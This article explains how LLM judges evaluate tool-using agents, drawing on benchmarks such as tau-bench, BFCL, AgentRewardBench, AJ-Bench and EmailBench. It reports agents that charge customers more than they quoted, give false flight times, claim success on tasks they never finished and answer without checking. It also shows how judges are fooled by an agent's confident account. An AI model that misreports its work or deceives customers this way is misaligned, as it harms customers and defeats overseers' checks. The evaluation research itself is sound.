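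*What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives this question to a dedicated judge, which checks that each step has a basis in the earlier context, that the agent follows its instructions and that it recovers from errors. A separate judge handles redundant calls and wasted effort, so an inefficient run isn't automatically judged illogical.

The judges were tested on 59 runs of a research agent in which experts had marked 281 errors. Annotators assigned 140 of these to logical consistency, and the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, found 116 of them, a recall of 83%. Its precision was 76%, but the published numbers imply that the other 36 items it flagged were also real errors, which the annotators had assigned to other categories. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often the judge objects to a sound step.

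The main risk of using logical flow as a criterion is that the judge may report a gap in a valid run. In the shortcut run, it may do so because the agent changed the order without reading it first, although the customer's message supplied everything the agent needed. The same can happen when an agent makes several lookups at once or tries one tool and then switches to a better one. If the log leaves out the agent's reasoning, the judge can't see the reason for an odd step, even if there was one.

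Most of these problems can be avoided by asking the judge a narrower question, which is whether the agent acted on information that neither the customer nor a tool had supplied, or acted against information that a tool had returned. The judge should have to name the step and the missing or contradictory information.

### Corrupt success

The agent that guessed the order number left the database in the right state, but few shops would want it to work that way. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call a run a corrupt success if it reaches the correct end state but breaks rules in the process. They measured how often this happens on tau-bench's airline and retail tasks, with three models as agents and four attempts per task.

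GPT-5 received the policy, the task's expected result and the full transcript, and scored each run 1 or 0 on each of six criteria.

- Policy compliance: the agent's actions follow the company's rules.
- Policy faithfulness: what the agent tells the customer about the rules is true.
- Execution consistency: the actions the agent claims to have taken match its calls.
- Data faithfulness: the agent reports prices, times and other data as the tools returned them.
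- Intent adherence: the agent respects the customer's stated wishes.
- Question fulfilment: the agent answers every direct question or explains why it can't.

Cao and colleagues then multiplied tau-bench's own result, also 1 or 0, by all six values, so a success becomes a failure if any of the six is 0.

| Domain | Agent | Success rate | Success rate with all six criteria | Corrupt share of successes |
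|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| Retail | Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Retail | Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Airline | Kimi-K2-Thinking | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Airline | Mistral-Large-3 | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The often-cited range of 27% to 78% comes from the last column. Applying the criteria also changes the ranking on the retail tasks, where Mistral-Large-3 drops from above Kimi-K2-Thinking to below it.

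These figures include more than the successes in which an agent skipped a required call or made a forbidden one. Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 corrupt successes from the airline tasks by hand, and their tallies add up to 178 violations. Of these, 95 were false statements about the policy or the data. Only 50 were breaches of policy compliance, and in some of those the agent offered something the policy forbids but made no call. Checks on calls would miss most of what this study counts as corruption.

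The manual review confirmed 124 of the 131 cases, so few of the judge's flags were false alarms. But the review covered only runs the judge had flagged, so it can't show how many violations the judge missed in the remaining successes. This matters when comparing agents, because GPT-5 judged its own runs as well as its competitors', and its own runs had the lowest corrupt share.

A second check compared the agents' calls with the benchmark's reference calls. In about 90% of the cases where the judge had reported an unnecessary or disallowed call, the run contained a call missing from the reference. This doesn't fully confirm the judge's reports, because a legitimate call on an unforeseen path would also be missing from the reference.

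### Did such a run complete the task?

Whether a judge should fail a run that ends in the correct state depends on which rule the agent broke. In one tau-bench airline run, Mistral-Large-3 told a customer that an upgrade would cost $69. The customer agreed, and the agent charged $209. Tau-bench counted the run as a success because the database matched the expected state, but a judge should fail it because the customer had not agreed to pay $209.

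In another run, Kimi-K2-Thinking booked the right flights but told the customer that one of them left at 5 p.m. when it left at 11 p.m. A single pass or fail can't record both that the agent completed the change and that it misinformed the customer.

Other runs passed by accident. A customer wanted to move three passengers to business class for less than $1,000 extra, which wasn't possible, so the correct outcome was to change nothing. Mistral-Large-3 mistook the price for one passenger for the total and quoted $474. The customer accepted, but the conversation ended before the agent changed the database, so the run got full marks. When the right outcome is no change, a correct refusal leaves the same final state as doing nothing, so the expected outcome also has to include what the agent should tell the customer.

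Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats all violations as equally serious, and they suggest weighting them by risk. Giving two verdicts is simpler for a judge of task completion. The first covers the result and the few rules whose violation would make the shop reject it, such as those on identification, consent and forbidden writes. The second covers the agent's conduct. A company deciding whether to deploy an agent can require it to pass both, and a benchmark can publish the pass rate for each.

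In the prompt for the shirt exchange, this means two more criteria and a separate list.

```
4. The agent called find_user before its first write call.
5. If the agent quoted a price difference, it charged or refunded
   exactly that amount.
```

CONDUCT (does not affect the verdict)
List every statement to the customer that the shop's records or
policy contradict. Quote the statement and the evidence against it.
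```

The judge also needs the shop's policy as evidence, and the line for PASS must now require all five criteria. The rule that accepts calls in any order needs an exception for criterion 4. The conduct list should come before the verdict so that the verdict stays on the last line.

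## Checking the parameters of each call

An agent can make all the right API calls and still exchange the wrong shirt if one parameter is wrong. Code can check most parameters, as long as it ignores differences that don't matter. A judge is useful mainly for values that can be written differently but mean the same thing.

### How BFCL checks a call

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) uses an abstract syntax tree to compare each call with a reference. The tree records the structure of code without its punctuation and spacing. For an API call, it contains the function's name and each parameter with its value. The checker goes through the tree in the order given in a developer's *bfcl guide* and never runs the function. The method was designed to scale to thousands of functions.

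1. Function name: it must match the reference. A dot may turn into an underscore, because some model providers rename functions this way.
2. Parameters present: the call must include every required parameter and none that the function doesn't define.
3. Types: each value must have the right type, although a whole number may stand in for a decimal.
4. Values: each value must match the reference, which may list several accepted values. Comparisons of text ignore spaces.

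*Reasoning through Exploration* (2025), a study on training models to call functions, mentions further strict rules. List items must be in the same order as in the reference, and if a task needs several calls, one wrong call means all the calls fail.

Small changes to the exchange_item call show what these rules do.

| Change to the call | BFCL's rules | Should it fail? |
|---|---|---|
| parameters in a different order | pass | no |
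| size missing | fail | yes |
| order_id = 4402 instead of 4420 | fail | yes |
| order_id = "4420", as text instead of a number | fail | only if the shop's software rejects it |
| payment = "giftcard" instead of "gift card" | pass | no, if the shop's software accepts it |
| a pickup date of "6 December 2026" instead of "2026-12-06" | fail | no, if the shop's software accepts it |

The last row is a false fail. The developer could add the second form to the accepted values, but would also have to think of "Dec 6, 2026" and every other way to write the date. Vaghasiya and colleagues found that this kind of rigid matching rejects valid runs.

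Giving the same rules to a judge doesn't help much. The judge prompt in *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, requires strict adherence to BFCL's standards, including exact function and parameter names. But it also lets the judge accept a number sent as text if the meaning is the same, so the judge and BFCL's program can disagree about the fourth row. *Notation Matters* (2026), a comparison of data formats for agents, points out that a program can apply such exact rules without the cost and variance of a judge.

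### A judge for one call at a time

A list of accepted answers is too rigid for some parameter values. *VoiceAgentBench* (Jain, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) tests voice assistants with more than 6,000 spoken requests in English and six Indian languages. In one of its sample answers, the user asks about the largest city in "America" and the agent passes "United States" as the region, which a strict comparison with the user's own word would reject.

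Code therefore checks the tool's name and the call's structure, and a judge, GPT-4o-mini, checks the values. The judge receives the user's request, one of the agent's calls and the corresponding reference call. It is prompted to decide only whether the core values are valid for the request, not whether the agent dealt with the whole request. It must ignore differences in format and data type, such as "3" versus 3 or "True" versus true.

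Checking values separately from structure makes a large difference to the scores. One of the systems combined a speech recogniser with Llama 3.3 70B. On English requests that needed a single tool, its calls had a valid structure in 92.4% of cases and correct values in 72.0%. On chains of dependent calls, the figures were 42.5% and 10.0%. Some of the wrong values may come from misheard speech, but a check of structure alone would still pass them. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) deliberately adds this kind of error to runs, using a wrong value that still satisfies the function's formal definition.

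The flexible prompt can miss a wrong identifier. Suppose a shop numbers each version of a shirt, and the customer wants the purple one in size S, which is item 7718. The agent sends 7781, the purple one in size M. The customer never mentioned a number, so the judge can't tell from the request that 7781 is wrong. The prompt includes the reference call only "for guidance", so the judge might treat the different number as an acceptable variation and pass the call.

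*FamilyTool* (2025), a benchmark for personalised tool use, gives its judge the request, the tool's documentation and the agent's call, but no reference call. The judge picks one of five labels, with separate ones for malformed calls, calls that don't match the request, and calls with minor problems such as an arbitrarily chosen true-or-false option. A developer learns more from these labels than from a single score. But without a reference call, the judge has even less to check an item number against.

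### Sorting parameters by the check they need

The solution is to choose a check for each parameter instead of a single check for the whole call. For example, exchange_item might also take the new item's number, a pickup date, a gift-wrap option, the reason for the exchange and the price difference.

| Kind of parameter | Reference for the shirt | Check | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | new_item = 7718 | compare exactly, and trace the number to an earlier tool reply | 7718 | 7781 |
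| Amount or date | pickup_date = 2026-12-06 | convert both values to one form, then compare | 6 December 2026 | 2026-12-07 |
| Option with a default | gift_wrap = false | fill in the default if the option is missing, then compare | option missing | true |
| Free text | reason = "wants a different colour" | have a judge compare the meaning | "would prefer purple" | "arrived damaged" |
| Computed value | difference = 4.00 | recompute it from the two prices, 29.00 − 25.00 | 4.00 | 29.00 |

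Only free text and, sometimes, the names of people and places need a judge. Code can ignore capital letters when comparing names, but it can't match "Bob" with "Robert", which "Bob" may be short for. If the name belongs to a customer, comparing the account number is safer.

To convert a date, the program needs the date format (06/12/2026 can mean 6 December or 12 June) and the day on which the customer said "tomorrow". Another sample answer in VoiceAgentBench turns "around the twentieth of September" into 2024-09-20, although the user didn't name a year. An evaluator that accepts only 2024 would fail an agent that runs the same task in 2026 and sensibly chooses 2026. The expected outcome should therefore include the date on which the task takes place.

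A check on an amount should include its unit, because comparing only the numbers treats 40 milligrams and 40 grams as equal and rejects 400 cents when the reference is 4 dollars. Computed amounts also need a small tolerance for rounding. For example, in *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), a checker for a simulated refund desk flags any refund that is off by a cent or more.

Leaving out an option that has a default is the same as setting it to that default. Any other value needs a basis in the request or the shop's policy. An agent that sets gift_wrap to true without being asked may add a charge to the customer's bill.

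As with the choice of calls, parameter mistakes matter most in write calls that succeeded. A value in an unusual format is harmless if the tool accepted it and parsed it correctly, which the tool's response may show.

### Tracing identifiers to tool replies

An exact comparison requires someone to know the right identifier in advance. Nobody does in a live service, but a program can still check where the agent got the identifier. Mohammadi's checker keeps a pool of known values as it reads through the run. The pool starts with the email address and order number from the request, and the checker adds every value in the reply to each successful call. It flags any traced parameter whose value isn't in the pool.

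Failed calls add nothing to the pool. Otherwise, an agent could invent an order number, receive an error message that repeats it, and then appear to have a source for it. The checker traces email addresses, order numbers, item numbers and refund amounts, but not free text such as the reason for passing a case to a colleague. It caught all 50 item numbers that Mohammadi invented as a test, though these were easy cases because looking them up also produced an error.

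In the shirt exchange, suppose the agent looks up the available shirts and the reply lists 7718 for size S and 7781 for size M. If the agent then sends 7187, the checker flags it because the number isn't in the pool, but it would pass 7781, which is in the pool but is the wrong size. Tracing therefore detects invented identifiers but not a wrong choice among real ones. To detect a wrong choice, the program has to find the purple size S entry in the reply and compare its number with the one in the call.

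A pool of bare values can also produce accidental matches. If a shop accepts returns for 30 days, the number 30 is in the pool, and a refund of $30 appears to have a source even if the correct amount is $25. Mohammadi's checker has a separate rule that compares refunds with the authorised amount. A more general remedy is to store each value with its field name, so that a number of days can't match a sum of money. Tracing can also flag correct computed values, such as the price difference of 4.00, because they may not appear in any reply.

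A reference call can specify where an identifier comes from instead of its value, so that it still works if the value changes between runs. VoiceAgentBench does this for chains of dependent calls. In one task, a user wants to pay an electricity bill. The agent has to list the electricity companies and then fetch the bill, and the reference gives the company's number as "the id in the first result" of the list. But the user doesn't say which company supplies them, and the first one on the list may be wrong. It would be better to select the company from the user's account, just as the shirt's number should come from the entry with the right colour and size.

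### How often judges notice wrong values

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) calls a judge's failure to notice wrong values "argument blindness". It proposes tests that take a correct run and either corrupt one value, such as by reversing a piece of text or shifting a number, or remove a required parameter. The published experiments cover only written answers, so they don't show how common argument blindness is.

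*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) did measure it. The study took correct runs, some of them scripted, of agents working with simulated patient records, and made copies with one error each. Six openly available models judged the originals and the copies separately. The table shows the four kinds of error that concern parameters. The judges saw the whole run, including the tool replies, and had instructions to check each step. The rule-based program did not have the reference answers.

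| Planted error | Faulty runs | Caught by the average judge | Caught by the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| another patient's number | 60 | 98% | 100% |
| dose 10 times too high or too low | 18 | 93% | 100% |
| wrong unit, same number | 60 | 99% | 30% |
| valid code for the wrong test, drug or referral | 60 | 95% | 0% |

Under these conditions, the average judge flagged about 6% of the correct runs. The program scored low because its rules covered patient identity and doses but not codes. The benchmark's own grader, which uses reference answers and rules for each type of order, caught every error in the table. A judge is therefore most useful for parameters that have neither a reference answer nor a rule.

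MedGemma, a model tuned for medicine, missed four of the nine doses that were ten times too high, a serious weakness that the averages don't show. The other five judges, including Gemma 3, the general model of the same size, missed none.

A wrong item number in the shirt exchange could be harder to notice than these errors. Ghafouri changed only one step per run, so a judge could still see the right patient number in other steps and notice the mismatch. If an agent picks the wrong patient at the start and uses that number throughout, there is no mismatch to notice. A tenfold dose is also a large error, and the runs were short, with at most eight rounds. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), in which models judge every step of a run, lists overlooked tool-call errors among the models' typical mistakes. Their accuracy at finding the first error, whatever its type, was 11 to 22 percentage points lower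 on the longest quarter of runs.

### Why the judge needs the tool replies

Suppose a user asks for the purple shirt in size S, and two runs make the same calls, ending in an exchange for item 7718. The shop's reply lists 7718 as the size S shirt in one run and the size M shirt in the other, so only the first exchange is right. A judge that sees only the request and the calls gets identical input for both runs and can't tell them apart, even with a better model or a stricter prompt. A reference call with the correct item number would solve this, but then a program could make the comparison.

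Ghafouri tested how much the replies help. When the judges saw the request, the calls and the final answer but no replies, they flagged 39% of the correct runs as faulty. With the replies, they flagged 7%. The replies also added 39 percentage points to the gap between the share of faulty runs flagged and the share of correct originals flagged. Without the replies, the judges flagged so many runs that they caught all 12 of the most dangerous errors, but they also failed many correct runs. A judge that accepts runs more readily would make the opposite mistake without the replies and accept item 7781.

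## Judging the final state, and what the judge must see

A judge can check every parameter and still not know what the calls did. Three things can suggest that a run succeeded: the tool replied without an error, the agent told the customer that it had finished, and the shop's records changed as the customer asked. Only the records determine whether the customer gets the purple shirt.

| Run | Reply to exchange_item | Agent's last message | Order 4420 afterwards | Completed? |
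|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right exchange | accepted | "exchanged" | purple, size S | yes |
| Wrong size | accepted | "exchanged" | purple, size M | no |
| No exchange | never called | "exchanged" | blue, size M | no |
| Lost reply | connection error | "exchanged", after reading the order again | purple, size S | yes |

### Successful calls in failed tasks

*EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) tested eight model configurations on 206 office tasks in a simulated mailbox with a calendar, contacts and to-do lists. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, made 1,170 calls, 99.7% of which ran without an observed failure, but it passed 33.5% of the tasks.

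A call can run without errors and still fetch the wrong messages or do only part of the job. An agent that makes no calls also has no failed calls. GPT-5 failed 163 tasks, 71 of them without using any tools.

Some failures weren't the agents' fault. Thirty tasks named a user other than the one whose mailbox the agents could access, and some tasks needed tools that the agents lacked. But missing access doesn't seem to explain the low score, because Sonnet passed an even smaller share (28.3%) of the 152 tasks without a known access problem. Nobody compared the grades with human judgments.

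Checks on the final state can also miss failures. In one task, the agent had to sort unread mail into folders in a set order and report the final counts. The run passed all six code checks, even though the agent made 29 calls, created the same three folders twice, used up its 15 rounds and ended by saying it would fetch more mail. Each task's score is the average of the code checks and an LLM judge's ratings. This run scored 0.50, exactly the pass mark, and failed only because the benchmark treated the judge's criterion as critical.

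The simulated mailbox may have contributed to this failure. It kept showing messages in their original places after the agent had moved them, so the moves would have looked unsuccessful to an agent that checked again. The six checks were incomplete either way. For example, checking that a folder exists doesn't show that the right messages are in it.

### Comparing the records with a target state

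One remedy for incomplete checks is to compare the whole database with a target. For the shirt, this takes four steps.

1. Save the shop's database as it is before the run.
2. Carry out a correct exchange on one copy, which then holds the target state.
3. Let the agent work on a second copy.
4. Compare the two copies.

tau2-bench makes the comparison with a hash, a short code that a program computes from the data. Two identical databases have the same hash, and two different ones almost certainly don't. This is fast, and it catches damage that nobody thought to look for, such as the cancellation of another order.

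But a hash comparison counts every difference, including harmless ones. If the shop stores the reason for an exchange, "would prefer purple" instead of "wants a different colour" changes the hash and fails a correct run. Vaghasiya and colleagues found 11 wrong verdicts among 112 tau2-bench retail runs. Eight were correct runs marked as failures, which they attribute to strict checks on the database or the agent's wording. BFCL's comparison of simulator states has the same weakness. In a set of 50 multi-turn tasks, it reported "state mismatch" for 20 of 25 failures. In some of those, the agent had left out a required action, but in others the state differed only in punctuation or in a field unrelated to the task.

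A hash also can't show what differs, but a program can compare the records before and after the run and list the changed fields.

```
order 4420, item 1, colour         blue -> purple
order 4420, item 1, size           M -> S
order 4420, exchange reason        (empty) -> "would prefer purple"
order 4420, last updated           09:12 -> 14:30
gift card, balance                 40.00 -> 36.00
```

The colour, size and balance must match the target exactly. A judge can assess the reason, and the program should ignore the update time. If anything else differs, the agent changed something unexpected, and the run fails or goes to a person.

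The list can also miss errors. If the agent charged the gift card twice and then refunded one charge, the final balance would look right, but the shop's payment log would show both charges.

### When the target is no change

In one tau2-bench retail task, a customer asked to return two orders. The agent transferred the customer to a human colleague without calling the return tool, and the run passed. The expected final state was an unchanged database, and no other criterion required a return. Vaghasiya and colleagues count this as a false pass.

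They don't explain why the target contained no return. A transfer may have been reasonable if the shop's policy ruled out the return, but the target was wrong if the policy allowed it. As in the business-class case, an unchanged database doesn't show whether the agent acted correctly, so the task needs another criterion, such as a transfer for a stated reason.

A developer can run a dummy agent that makes no calls and answers every message with "OK". If it passes a task, the expected outcome for that task is incomplete.

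### Three ways to show a judge a run

A web agent often works on sites whose database the evaluator can't read, so the judge has to rely on the pages and the agent's actions. AgentRewardBench (Lù et al., 2025) is a useful baseline here because it compares judges that see different parts of a run.

Four agents, built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL, attempted 351 tasks from five benchmarks. The tasks included shopping, posting in forums, searching the open web and managing IT tickets. The Llama agent skipped one benchmark because it can't process images. Six experts then labelled the 1,302 runs. They saw the agent's actions and reasoning and a screenshot of every step, and could open the website if the screenshots weren't enough.

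None of the 12 judges saw that much. They followed three designs.

- Agent Eval Refine (AER), from an earlier study, shows the judge all the agent's actions and reasoning, plus the last page. The page comes as a screenshot or as a description by another model.
- NNetNav, also from an earlier study, has a model describe how the page changed at each step. The judge reads a summary of these changes and rates the run from 1 to 5, and a rating of 4 or 5 counts as success.
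- The simplified judge, which Lù and colleagues designed, sees the actions and reasoning plus the last page, either as a screenshot or as an accessibility tree. The tree is a text outline of the page's headings, buttons and fields, like the one a screen reader uses.

| Design | Last page | Judge model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AER | screenshot | GPT-4o | 67.6% | 71.5% |
| AER | description | GPT-4o | 67.7% | 71.9% |
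| Simplified | screenshot | GPT-4o | 68.1% | 80.3% |
| Simplified | accessibility tree | GPT-4o | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Simplified | accessibility tree | Llama 3.3 | 67.7% | 79.0% |
| NNetNav | only in the summary of changes | Llama 3.3 | 52.5% | 82.4% |

The two Llama rows are the most informative, because the same model's precision was 15 points lower when it read a summary. The prompts and answer formats also differed, so the summary may not be the only cause. With GPT-4o, precision hardly depended on the design, so the extra model that describes the page brought no benefit.

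Both the best judge and each judge's precision varied by benchmark. GPT-4o with the accessibility tree reached 94.6% precision on WorkArena, a set of basic tasks in business software, but only 63.0% on its harder successor, WorkArena++. Part of this drop is expected, because precision falls when successes are rarer. According to the experts, the agents completed 50% to 69% of the WorkArena tasks and 9% to 18% of the WorkArena++ tasks.

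### Screenshot, page structure, both or neither

Lù and colleagues also varied the inputs of one simplified judge, built on the small model GPT-4o mini. Every version received the goal and the agent's actions and reasoning.

| Last page shown as | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| screenshot only | 64.5% | 78.3% | 70.8% |
| accessibility tree only | 61.5% | 86.1% | 71.7% |
| both | 62.1% | 81.7% | 70.6% |
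| neither | 60.7% | 73.9% | 66.7% |

Without seeing the last page, the judge still recognised about three quarters of the successful runs, so it must have based many of its verdicts on the agent's own account. Seeing the page mainly helped it recognise more successes. Precision rose by at most four points, so the page did little to make a "pass" more trustworthy.

The judge had the best precision with the screenshot alone and the best recall with the tree alone. The researchers conclude that the additional information distracted the judge when it had both, but differences of a few points with one small model are weak evidence for that. *AJ-Bench* later tested the same choice on office software with two newer models. Screenshots worked best for Word documents and the combination worked best for Excel sheets. For PowerPoint, the tree did about as well as the combination.

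No single format will probably suit every task. The judge needs the screenshot if the task depends on where something appears on the page, but the tree is better if the task depends on the exact text in a field or on an attribute that isn't visible.

### Four errors

Lù and colleagues reviewed the GPT-4o judge's mistakes and described four common types, but did not count how often each occurred. All four of their examples are false passes.

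- **Grounding mismatch.** The user wanted the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second product in the first row but wrote that it had picked the right one. The judge had no screenshot and believed it.
- **Misleading reasoning.** The agent had to filter a list by a unique ID. Several attempts failed, after which it stated that it had applied the filter. The judge repeated this in its own explanation.
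- **Missed instruction details.** The user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent found it and put it in the cart but never placed the order. The judge wrote that the agent had purchased it.
- **Misunderstood actions.** The user asked for the driving time between two places in Pittsburgh. The agent found it, then reported the task as infeasible instead of giving the answer. The judge saw the driving time on the screen and passed the run.

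More evidence could have prevented the first three mistakes. A screenshot of the product grid shows which item the agent chose, the list shows whether a filter is active, and the account's order history shows whether anyone bought the cereal. In the driving-time case, the judge already had the relevant screen but lacked an explanation of the agent's last action, which a short description of each available action could have provided.

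### What partial views leave out

A summary drops details before anyone knows which of them will matter. "The agent exchanged the shirt for a purple one" describes both the right exchange and the wrong one, for size M. The judge in EmailBench also reads a shortened record of the calls, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its ability to verify individual actions. If a run is too long for the judge, it is safer to have code shorten the tool replies by a fixed rule, keep all identifiers and amounts, and mark every cut.

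The last screen shows only the page on which the agent stopped. If that page says "exchange accepted" without giving a size, the judge can't tell which shirt the customer will get. It also can't see an order that the agent cancelled three pages earlier. (A judge that relies on the last screen may fail correct runs as well.)

AgentRewardBench offers some evidence that judges are bad at detecting such damage. The judges also had to say whether the agent had taken unnecessary actions that could have side effects. GPT-4o with the accessibility tree flagged 92% of the runs in which the experts had seen such actions, but only 8% of its flags were correct. No judge had a precision above 14%. Since a program can list the changes, a judge shouldn't have to infer from the actions and the last page that nothing else changed.

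The alternative is to show the judge every screen. In *OSWorld-Pro*, GPT-5.6 Sol received the whole run in a single request, sometimes with hundreds of screenshots. Its verdict on whether the agent had completed a subgoal matched the human label in 94.1% of cases, close to the 95.6% for an independent human reviewer. Judging 305 tasks cost about $250, or 82 cents per task. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna matched the labels in 91.2% of cases and cost 5 cents per task. The researchers also tried other companies' models, but requests of this size, up to 500 megabytes, caused errors.

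These figures look much better than those from AgentRewardBench, but the models, tasks and measure all differ, so the extra screenshots may explain only part of the improvement. Agreement on subgoals is also easier to reach than agreement on whole tasks. Tasks have 9.2 subgoals on average, so if errors were independent, the judge would get every subgoal right in only about 57% of tasks, and the human reviewer in about 66%. Errors probably cluster in difficult tasks, which would make both percentages higher.

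### Judging the final reply alone

A judge that sees only the agent's final reply can't tell whether the agent looked anything up. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes an agent that had to find out whether someone had created a certain page in a company's internal wiki on a certain date. The page existed, but the agent never opened it and answered that there was no such page.

Flynt gave two judges the question and the reply, but not the record of the run or the correct answer. Kimi-K2.6 scored the reply 0.90 and ChatGPT-5.5 scored it 0.85. Kimi's assessment praised the agent for checking "all Confluence activity on that date" in the wiki software, although nothing the judge was given could confirm that the agent had done so. Flynt's own program, which compares the recorded calls with a list of places where the agent should have looked, scored the answer 0 and the run as a whole 0.19.

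Flynt concludes that LLM judges, by design, can't detect this kind of failure. That holds for judges that see only the reply, but Flynt didn't test one that had the full record. The answer was also false, so a judge with the correct answer could have rejected it without knowing anything about the agent's search. Flynt chose this single case as an illustration, so it gives no error rate.

The judge needs the record of the run to catch an unsupported answer that happens to be true. Suppose the support agent tells the customer that the purple shirt is out of stock in size S, but never checked. If the shirt is out of stock, the reply matches any reference answer. Only the missing lookup shows that the agent guessed and would give the same answer when the shirt was in stock. For any claim that something doesn't exist, the judge should see where the agent looked and what it found.

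The judge also needs the agent's starting prompt. Flynt points out that the record won't include a document that the software placed in that prompt before the run began, so the agent may have had good evidence without making a call.

Showing the judge the agent's reasoning is riskier than showing it the tool replies. The reasoning can explain an odd step, which helps the judge assess logical flow. But the filter example shows how easily a judge accepts a false statement in the reasoning, and confident closing messages have a similar effect. One solution is to split the judging into two requests. In the first, the judge decides on the result using only the calls, replies and records. In the second, it sees the reasoning and assesses the agent's conduct.

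### Judges that inspect the environment

A developer can give the judge tools to look for evidence instead of choosing the evidence in advance. AJ-Bench, from April 2026, compares judges that only read the record with judges that can also inspect the environment. It contains 516 runs on 155 tasks in web research, files and databases, and office software.

For tasks involving files, databases or office software, the researchers replay the agent's recorded actions in a fresh copy of the environment to recreate the final state. The judge can then open files, query the database or operate the office program before deciding. For web research, it can visit the pages the agent cites.

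Tools raised the average F1 score of GPT-5-mini from 59.0% to 72.4%, and that of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 64.5% to 77.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the judges that only read the record, reached 75.1%. A cheaper model with tools can therefore match or beat a stronger one without them. The F1 score does not show an important difference between the two kinds of error, which can be seen in the results for DeepSeek-V3.2. In each cell, the first figure is for reading only and the second is with tools.

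| Tasks | Runs | F1 score | Failed cases it passed | Successful cases it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web research, many items | 27 | 64% → 72% | 44% → 41% | 30% → 17% |
| Web research, in depth | 156 | 63% → 82% | 21% → 36% | 49% → 17% |
| Files | 129 | 60% → 73% | 50% → 49% | 30% → 9% |
| Databases | 100 | 66% → 73% | 70% → 57% | 11% → 6% |
| PowerPoint | 42 | 58% → 83% | 11% → 11% | 54% → 21% |
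| Word | 24 | 70% → 79% | 39% → 28% | 25% → 17% |
| Excel | 38 | 70% → 80% | 33% → 19% | 28% → 21% |

The tools reduced false fails in every row. They helped much less with false passes, which increased for in-depth research. On file tasks, the judge still passed half of the failed runs, even though it could open every file. By contrast, GPT-5-mini's false passes fell from 37% to 9% on Excel tasks and from 40% to 18% on research with many items, though its false fails on that research rose from 37% to 41%.

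A judge that has access to the evidence may still use it badly. When DeepSeek judged file tasks with tools, 56% of its errors came from misreading what a tool returned, and 37% from drawing the wrong conclusion from correct evidence. Only about 5% came from failing to make a necessary call. In one task, the agent had to repair a neural network in which one layer was set up for 256 inputs but would receive 512. The agent changed an unrelated line. The judge read the whole file and followed the agent's change through the code, but never checked the faulty layer. Running the network once would probably have exposed the fault.

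The gains also depend on the model and the agent framework. Four further models scored higher with tools in 11 of 12 comparisons, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on file tasks fell from 69.8% to 62.7%. In a different agent framework, GPT-5-mini scored 51.1% on research with many items, below the 60.8% it had scored by reading alone. Some of the groups are small, so the Word figures in particular could change considerably in other runs.

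A judge that inspects the final state with tools costs more to run than one that only reads. AJ-Bench doesn't report a price per verdict, but it limited its main comparison to two models with tools because of budget. Each office run needed its own cloud computer. Limiting the judge to fewer steps saves money but reduces accuracy. Scores rose as the step limit increased, with the largest gains when the limit was low.

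Replaying a run also requires an environment that a developer can reset and that reacts the same way each time. The researchers removed office tasks with unpredictable pop-up windows for this reason. A shop can't replay a real exchange, but it can give the judge a read-only copy of its records from when the run ended. A copy is better than the live database because the customer or a colleague may have changed the live order since then, and a judge with write access could change it too.

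### Evidence for the shirt exchange

The prompt for the shop's agent already requires the API calls and replies, the shop's records before and after the run, and the shop's policy. A program should fetch the records from the database, because the agent may have looked up the wrong order. To reach a verdict on order 4420, the judge should also receive the following.

- **The whole conversation,** including the customer's answer when the agent quoted the price difference.
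- **A list of all other records that changed.** If nothing changed, the list should state this explicitly, so that the judge doesn't mistake missing data for an unchanged database.
- **The log of charges and refunds** during the run.
- **The catalogue entries for the purple shirt,** with item numbers, sizes, prices and stock at the time.
- **A description of each tool,** including what happens to the request when the agent transfers the customer to a colleague.
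- **The way the run ended,** which may be a decision by the agent, a step limit or a crash.

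## Handling timeouts, invalid actions and unsolvable tasks

Some runs end before the agent has had a fair chance to finish. In an online shopping task, for example, the connection to the shop's server may drop, the agent may run out of steps, or the customer may ask for a shirt the shop doesn't sell. The evaluator still has to record a result for these runs, and how it scores them can change the success rate by ten percentage points or more.

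### CoEvolve's timeout note

CoEvolve's prompt tells the judge to ignore every "Connection timeout" and "No valid action" message, "because it is very likely that it is the former". Yang and colleagues don't elaborate, but they probably mean that when the model behind the agent doesn't answer in time, the software receives an empty reply, finds no action in it and reports "No valid action". If the judge counted that message against the run, it could reject a sound training task because of a network fault.

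But the same message can appear when the agent answered but the software couldn't execute the answer. The support agent is at fault if, for example, it writes "I will now exchange the shirt" without making a call, or calls a tool named swap_item that doesn't exist.

If exchange_item times out, the agent sees the same message whether the request never reached the shop or the shop exchanged the shirt and only the reply got lost.

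The next sentence of the prompt limits the harm by forbidding a pass if the agent never called the correct API or didn't achieve the result. The table shows how both instructions apply to five runs.

| What happened | Verdict under both instructions | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| get_order timed out, and the agent repeated it and exchanged the shirt | pass | pass |
| The agent sent a malformed exchange_item call, then corrected it | pass | pass |
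| The agent sent a malformed exchange_item call and stopped | fail | fail |
| exchange_item timed out before reaching the shop, and the agent stopped | fail | no completed exchange, so rerun |
| exchange_item timed out after the shop had made the exchange, and the agent stopped | unclear | pass, if the records show the exchange |

The two instructions are compatible if the judge ignores the timeout message but still requires evidence of the result. However, the judge may also ignore what the message implies, and pass a run because the exchange would have worked without the timeout. This risk is especially high for CoEvolve's judge because it sees only a summary and the final observation. If that observation is "Connection timeout", the judge has no record that could show whether the task was completed.

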